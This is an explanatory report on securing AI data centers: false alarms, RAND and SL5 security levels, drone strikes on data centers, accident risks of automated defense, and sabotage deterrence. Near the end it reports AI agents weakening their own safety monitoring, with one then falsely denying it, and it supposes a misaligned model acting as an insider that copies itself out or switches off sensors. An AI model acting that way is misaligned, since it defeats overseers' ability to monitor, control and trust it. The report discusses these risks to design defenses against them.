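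People who expect an attack also interpret what they see differently, as the Iranian crew that shot down flight 752 did. Shared alarms make this worse because they look like confirmation. Suppose the odds of an attack tonight are 1 to 1,000, and an alarm at a base is ten times as likely during an attack as on a quiet night. One alarm raises the odds to 1 to 100. Independent alarms at three bases would raise them to even. But if the first alarm set off the other two, they add no information and the odds stay at 1 to 100. A commander who sees three bases on alert and doesn't know the alarms are linked would overestimate the odds a hundredfold.

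When a false alarm leads a country to launch interceptors, an opponent who sees them take off may think the country is preparing to attack. If the opponent then raises its own readiness, that seems to confirm the original fear. The same could happen after a false alarm at a non-military site, since an attack on a data center can now be an act by one state against another.

### Slowing the chain

A second source should work like the call to Duluth, which succeeded because it did not depend on the faulty wire and reached people who knew what had happened. Having a second person look at the same picture is a weaker check. At Kenwood, Omnilert's reviewers and the principal took the image seriously, while three officials who saw the same alert dismissed it.

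Checking an alarm takes time, and in a crisis planners will be tempted to skip it. As a made-up example, suppose a two-minute call would catch 95 percent of mistaken alarms, but the delay would make the defense fail in 10 percent of real attacks.

| Share of alarms that are real | Mistaken launches prevented per 1,000 alarms | Failed defenses per 1,000 alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 949 | 0.1 |
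| 1 in 10 | 855 | 10 |

In the first case, the call is worth making unless a failed defense is more than about 9,500 times as bad as a mistaken launch. In the second, that threshold is about 86 times. The case for checking thus looks about a hundred times weaker in a crisis, even though the call still prevents nearly as many mistakes and each mistake can do far more harm. Planners should therefore set the rule beforehand and build it into the equipment, so that a frightened commander can't abandon the rule.

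When there is no time to check, the first response should be one that people can undo. Guards can lock doors and take up positions, and pilots can sit in their planes with the engines off. The closure of the airspace over El Paso was disruptive, but it lasted only about eight hours. A shot cannot be undone, and launching planes falls in between, because their commanders can recall them but an opponent cannot know that they will.

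Sites can also share information without triggering each other's responses. If Duluth had reported that a guard had shot at one unidentified figure, other bases could have sent guards to their own fences without starting any planes. This approach would delay the response somewhat if an attack were real and widespread. Each message should show where the alarm began, so that nobody counts the same alarm more than once. A cancellation should go to everyone who received the alarm and appear on the image itself, so that someone who has zoomed in, such as a principal examining a student's hand, still sees it.

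## Automated defense of AI data centers

An AI data center has the same kinds of fences, doors and cameras as a laboratory or a weapons plant, but a thief can steal its most valuable contents over the network. An attacker may want to copy the model weights, sabotage the model or its training, or destroy the building. Fences help keep out burglars but do little against hackers and nothing against missiles.

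Theft is attractive because training a model costs so much more than running a stolen one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its structure, which the weights may reveal. Thiergart's talk *Security* (2025) adds that a thief can strip out the model's safety training. Thiergart expects sabotage to become more tempting once AI does much of AI research, because a country whose work is interrupted at that point might never catch up.

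RAND's list of ways to steal model weights includes armed break-ins and military takeovers, and both have happened at ordinary data centers. Robbers overpowered a guard at a Chicago facility and took server equipment, in the fourth break-in there in two years. During Myanmar's 2021 coup, soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held employees at gunpoint if they resisted.

### RAND's five levels

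RAND grades security by the attackers it should stop. Security Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 2 should stop professionals looking for easy opportunities. The building must meet much stricter requirements at Levels 3 to 5.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Guarding | Independent layers of defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Data center guarded or locked at all times | 2 |
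| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Guards and digital systems on every route, so that no one or two people can get in without further approval | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Several armed guards and digital systems at all times, and nobody works alone | 8 |

A layer of security is independent only if it would still work after all the others failed. By that test, the sensors, cameras and guns on the Gaza barrier were closer to one layer than three, because they all depended on one control system.

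These requirements come from expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 specialists, who largely agreed about the lower levels but not about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for data centers that run finished models, which builders could use now with proven technology. One-way data links separate its parts, and engineers would prove mathematically that the most critical components work as intended. The design limits connectivity, keeps software fixed and restricts physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It doesn't suit a company that trains new models and changes its software daily.

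### What the SL5 standard asks for

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes security staff from AI companies, published the first draft of its standard in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

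The draft divides a site into Red Zones, where people may handle protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. Computers that use the weights directly sit in a "Weight Enclave" inside a Red Zone. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and its hardware limits how fast data can leave.

| Part of a Red Zone | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Building | Unbroken walls, floor and ceiling, no windows unless safety codes require them, and shielding against leaking radio signals |
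| Entrances | Two interlocking doors, more than one form of identification, and sensors that detect a second person slipping through |
| Intrusion detection | Sensors at every entry point and motion detectors inside |
| Response to an alarm | Within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its material |
| Staff | The highest of five clearance levels to enter without an escort, and two authorized people present at all times |

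The two response times come from US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, which give responders 15 minutes if the material is locked in approved containers and 5 minutes if it is not. A working server can't be locked in such a container, so the five-minute limit probably applies to most of an AI data center. Federal rules allow 15 minutes for laboratories with the most dangerous pathogens.

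The draft's physical requirements do not specify whether responders should be armed or what force they may use, and they do not mention patrol robots or remotely operated guns. RAND asks for armed guards at SL5 but does not explain when they should shoot. A US site could therefore meet the five-minute limit with private guards who, in most states, could not lawfully use deadly force just to stop someone from stealing model weights.

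Under the draft, a company's own security chief could certify its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such a certificate provides meaningful assurance. It might not, given that the two weakest BSL-4 laboratories had met their regulator's requirements. They also ask whether private background checks can be thorough enough without government help, and whether separate Red Zones can safely share power, cooling and fire suppression.

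Other standards don't fill these gaps. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that the standards in common use were not designed for AI training. For example, they don't define model weights, or the copies saved during a long training run, as critical assets. NIST, the US standards institute, has drafted an analysis of AI data center security, but it covers only the computing. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), NIST will cover the perimeter, the building and the staff in a related initiative. The draft does recommend a human in the loop for critical operations such as deploying a model, and it would be odd if the later work recommended less human control over machines that can injure someone.

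Spending on physical security has also been low as a share of construction budgets. Dunton (2025), writing for the Security Industry Association, reports that many data centers spend 5 percent or less, and that major companies building at scale sometimes spend less than 1 percent. The association represents companies that sell security equipment, so it has an interest in showing that these figures are too low. One percent of a $10 billion budget would be $100 million, so the percentage alone can't show whether a site is well protected.

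Few specialists think the industry is close to SL5. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, on the current path, AI will probably automate AI research before companies reach SL5.

### The strikes of 2026

Most of this planning focused on spies and thieves. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Amazon concluded in September that it could not restore data stored only at two of the sites. Most customers had recovered using backups or copies in other regions.

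Seven months later, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in less than a week.

| Date in October | Place | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Night of 7 to 8 | Sasovo | Fire and a complete shutdown |
| 9 | Kaluga | Several modules disabled |
| Night of 11 to 12 | Vladimir | Complete shutdown |

Ukraine was very likely targeting Yandex's data centers, since it hit two more of the company's sites within days of the first strike. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026) reports that the Sasovo data center, which was hit first, is inside a machine-tool plant, so that strike alone could have been aimed at something else. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the attacks as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, including one that damaged a major facility in Kyiv in July. Within days of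 the third Yandex strike, Ukraine also hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building.

After the first strike, Yandex's network connectivity fell to about 70 percent of normal, according to the monitoring group NetBlocks (Antoniuk, 2026, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*). *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that by the third strike, the disruption had spread to payments and deliveries across the country. No injuries were reported at Sasovo or Kaluga. The strikes hit the data centers that housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which run on American chips that Russia can't easily replace. The Council on Foreign Relations expects little effect on the global AI race, because Russia was already years behind.

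In late August, about six weeks before the October strikes, President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure whose operators fail to protect it, including from drones. *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026) cites Russian reports that the rules affect data centers, especially those that serve banks and government agencies. Some operators had begun to protect their outdoor equipment, but six weeks was too short to rebuild anything, so the strikes are not a fair test of the decree. However, the Russian oil company Rosneft had already conceded in a leaked document that many such defenses, which include nets and smoke screens, can't guarantee that a site will escape explosions or debris.

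Clearances, interlocking doors and patrol robots would not have helped at any of these sites. Data centers are large, immobile and hard to hide. Having copies elsewhere helped Amazon's customers. A company can protect its weights from a drone strike in the same way, but every extra copy is another one that a thief could steal, and RAND advises companies to keep copies in as few places as possible. Encrypted backups in a vault far from the data center are a reasonable compromise if the company stores the keys separately and someone tests that the backups work.

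### What automation could offer

The best reason to automate the guarding of model weights is that people can be bribed or threatened. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of secretly working for an outsider, the chance that at least one guard does is about 9.5 percent for a force of 100 and about 3 percent for a force of 30. Part of that reduction is lost if the machines need outside technicians, because one technician with an administrator's password may be able to do more damage than a guard with a key.

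Having fewer armed guards also lowers the risk that one shoots a colleague by mistake. Machines notice some things faster than people. There are only five minutes to respond at a data center, so a camera that turns to an open door at once is more useful there than at a missile silo. Sensors also work much better in the rooms inside a data center than in open country, where there are deer, tumbleweed and fog.

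The harm that could follow the theft of a model strengthens the case for automated defense. If the stolen model could help to design a weapon, people with no connection to the company would bear much of the harm. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* argues that companies will spend too little on security for this reason, and proposes government-owned SL5 data centers at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The Defense Department would handle their physical security. Even a fairly high rate of harmless accidents might be acceptable if the automated defenses gave real protection against such a theft.

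### Five ways it could cause an accident

Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to anticipate accidents by identifying commands that a system might give wrongly, fail to give, or give at the wrong time. In *Applying STPA*, Comer and Young (2026) used it to plan the protection of an AI data center against attack by a state. Engineers can apply the same method to harm that the protection itself could cause.

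| Accident | Nearest documented case | New or familiar? |
|---|---|---|
| The system mistakes a harmless person or aircraft for an attacker | The US military shot down a border agency's drone in Texas in 2026 | Familiar, but with more bystanders |
| One vendor's error affects many sites | A CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers in 2024 | Familiar in kind, new in scale |
| A false or nuisance alarm stops the computing | Accidental release of fire-suppression gas at a Microsoft data center in 2017 | Familiar from reactors |
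| Another state takes a defensive act for an attack | Soviet reaction to a NATO exercise in 1983 | Familiar, with new causes |
| An AI agent exceeds its authority | OpenAI's agents weakened its monitoring in 2026 | Largely new |

Nearly everyone a data center's sensors detect works there or is passing by. If 300 people each pass through ten controlled doors a day, and the software wrongly flags one passage in 10,000, the site gets about 110 nuisance alarms a year. If there were one real intruder every ten years, about one alarm in 1,100 would be real. The two-person rule would cause more nuisance alarms, because a technician breaks it whenever their partner steps out for a minute.

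Data centers are also likely to draw protesters, since some states and localities have already imposed moratoriums on new ones. The protesters at Y-12 survived partly because nobody had a clear shot at them. At private sites in the United States, legal limits on guards reduce the danger for now, but it would grow if Congress let guards use more force or stop drones, or if soldiers replaced them. It would be highest near cities and airports, where far more harmless aircraft fly than over a missile field. Operators abroad may already be free to buy interceptors that launch automatically.

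On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines canceled thousands of flights. Customers had given the software deep access to their computers so that it could protect them. A bad update to a widely used alarm filter could similarly crash door or camera systems at many sites at once.

If 50 data centers each use different security software that fails independently one day a year, five or more will have a failure on the same day only about once in 9,000 years. But if the failures come from a faulty update that all 50 install, the software will fail at every site together one day a year. The total number of days lost is the same, but a capable attacker could wait for a shared failure, and the police could not send extra officers to every site at once.

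Nuclear forces have had smaller failures of this kind. In October 2010, an equipment fault at F.E. Warren cut a launch crew's communication with 50 missiles for about an hour. The Air Force owned all 50 and could send its own people to them, but no one is in charge of 50 data centers that have different owners and use the same vendor. The simplest precaution is to install an update at one site and run test crossings there before the other sites receive it.

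An alarm could stop a data center's computing by cutting power, disconnecting a network or erasing keys. False alarms could do the same. In September 2017, maintenance at a Microsoft data center in northern Europe accidentally released fire-suppression gas, although there was no fire or attack. The air handlers shut down automatically, as designed, and some servers then overheated or switched themselves off. Customers had problems for about seven hours. Nuclear reactors also shut down on false signals, and their operators accept this because failing to shut down when necessary would be much worse.

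Whether it is worth stopping a data center's chips after an alarm depends on how much a theft would cost. In a hypothetical example, stopping 100,000 chips for five hours costs $1 million, at $2 per chip-hour, and always prevents the theft if the alarm is real. If stolen weights would cause a loss of $1 billion, the stop is worthwhile only when at least one alarm in 1,000 is real. At the rate estimated for F.E. Warren, one real alarm in 20,800, the stop would cost about 20 times what it saved on average. If the loss would be $100 billion, it would save nearly five times its cost. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that lost computing time already complicates decisions about containing an incident.

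SL5 reduces the need for an automatic shutdown because it slows theft over the network. In one of RAND's two designs for storing weights, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network. At that rate, a two-terabyte set of weights would take 40 months to leave, so a guard has time to respond before anything irreversible happens. The limit does not stop someone from carrying off the equipment itself, so a break-in still needs a fast response.

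Stopping a model also disrupts the services that depend on it. The Yandex strikes interrupted payments and deliveries, and a mistaken shutdown of the same size would too. This is less of a problem when a data center is only training a model than when hospitals or banks are using it.

**Defensive acts can look like attacks.** In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in Eastern Europe on alert. Historians still disagree about how worried Soviet leaders were. A data center's interceptor could cause a similar scare if it strayed across a border or hit a foreign airliner, though no data center's defenses are publicly known to have caused one.

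A rival government could also misread a security upgrade. A company that switched to SL5 would disconnect its most important computers, restrict its staff and probably bring in more guards. The company might only be worried about spies, but a government that suddenly could no longer monitor the site might conclude that the company had made a breakthrough and was about to use it. Missile crews preparing for an exercise create the same ambiguity, but governments have decades of practice at announcing exercises to each other, and there is no similar custom for a company's security upgrade.

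State control makes such a mistake more serious. When a private guard shoots down a drone, a government can call it a crime or an accident. Under Nevo's plan, or after a takeover under the Russian decree, the same shootdown might be an act of the government itself. But a government can also use diplomatic channels and records of friendly flights that a company may not have.

**An agent that exceeds its authority.** AI agents can already manage software without constant supervision, and someone may put one in charge of alarms, doors and cameras. No public record shows an agent running the physical security of an AI data center. The closest warning comes from computer monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own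 monitoring* (2026) that one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the agents might merely have been too persistent, but had no satisfying explanation.

At a guarded site, the equivalent instruction might be to reduce nuisance alarms. An agent could follow it by switching off the sensor that produces most of them. People do similar things, as when an officer at Y-12 silenced one alarm without looking outside. But an agent can change every sensor on the perimeter, and copies of it can do the same at other sites. If an agent makes 1,000 changes a day at each site and oversteps once in a million changes, it will overstep about every 2.7 years at a single site and about every ten days across 100 sites.

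The agent may also be guarding a copy of itself. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model as an insider who might sabotage research or copy itself out of the building, but their first draft contains no measures specific to that threat. If the same model also controls the doors and the alarm log, the insider is also the guard. Weapons plants have had to worry about disloyal guards, but not about guards that are copies of what they protect.

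A site could let an agent add protection without letting it remove any. The agent might call a guard or turn on a camera by itself, but two people would have to approve before anyone disabled a sensor or opened a Red Zone. The SL5 draft calls for two-person approval of critical operations on weights. Added protection can also do harm, such as when a locked door traps someone, so staff inside would still need a mechanical way out. RAND's SL4 calls for uneditable monitoring logs, protected by hardware such as a one-way link to a separate network. Such a log would not stop an agent from weakening the alarms, but it would show what the agent had done if the agent later denied it.

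### Guards who can refuse

Some people worry about machine guards even if they work perfectly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that seizing power has always required many people's cooperation, and that AI could remove that need. Soldiers can refuse orders, but a machine that obeys anyone with the right password would not. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

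Guards at an AI data center might be ordered to keep out inspectors who have a warrant, or to let in someone who has no right to the model. Suppose each guard has a 20 percent chance of refusing or telling an outsider. With ten guards, the chance that at least one refuses or tells is 89 percent. If two operators run the same site with machines, the chance falls to 36 percent. The calculation assumes that guards decide independently, and an employer planning something unlawful would choose the most obedient ones.

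Human guards often obey orders they could refuse. The soldiers who entered Myanmar's data centers obeyed theirs, and the employees who resisted could not stop them. A few dozen guards can't hold off an army, so their refusal matters much less than the army's. A machine could also be stricter than a person if its designers required several people, including one outside the company, to approve certain orders before it carried them out.

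That last safeguard depends on who can change the machine. A company that owns the software can remove the rule, unless the outsider holds a key that the hardware requires. The Russian decree shows why this matters in practice. A government that takes over a site has to persuade or replace human guards, but if machines guard the site, it may need only the accounts that control them.

This objection applies much more strongly to replacing every guard than to using better sensors. A few guards who refused orders would seldom stop a determined government, but they could still tell a court or a journalist what those orders were. A site can preserve most of this benefit by keeping some guards and giving them a way to report orders to someone outside the chain of command.

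### Sabotage threats between AI powers

Some strategists think AI data centers should not be too well defended. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tried to dominate the others with a much more powerful AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first covertly and, as a last resort, by bombing the data centers. Each country would know this and hold back. On this view, conflict is less likely because drones can easily reach data centers.

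Under nuclear deterrence, each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, and defenses can upset that balance. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses by treaty in 1972, partly because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike first. Similarly, a country that saw its rival installing automatic interceptors around a data center might attack before they were finished.

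Critics doubt the comparison. A missile launch is obvious, but an AI project may become dangerous without outsiders noticing, so a rival has to guess when to act. Thiergart fears that waiting too long could mean losing for good. This risk gives each side a reason to strike early. A country can also copy its model's weights to a hidden site, in which case attacking the known site would start a conflict without stopping the project. Supporters reply that countries will consider sabotage whether or not anyone calls it deterrence, and that agreed warnings, inspections and remote sites would make sabotage less dangerous.

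The strikes of 2026 provide limited evidence. Russia hit a Ukrainian data center in July and Ukraine hit at least four Russian ones in October, so the prospect of retaliation deterred neither side. But the two countries were already at war, and neither was close to building the kind of AI that the theory is about. Iran's attacks had more effect on plans. The Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates, originally designed to cover ten square miles, is reportedly under review after Iran threatened it. This suggests threats can change where companies build, which is a much smaller effect than persuading a leading country to stop.

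Governments can protect data centers against theft without weakening a rival state's ability to destroy them. Locks, clearances and limits on outgoing data make weights harder to steal but do little to stop a state that is willing to use missiles. The SL5 draft similarly sets lower requirements for a building meant only to prevent the theft of weights and keys than for one that must also withstand sabotage. Interceptors are harder to separate in this way, because a system that stops a terrorist's drone might also stop a rival state's.
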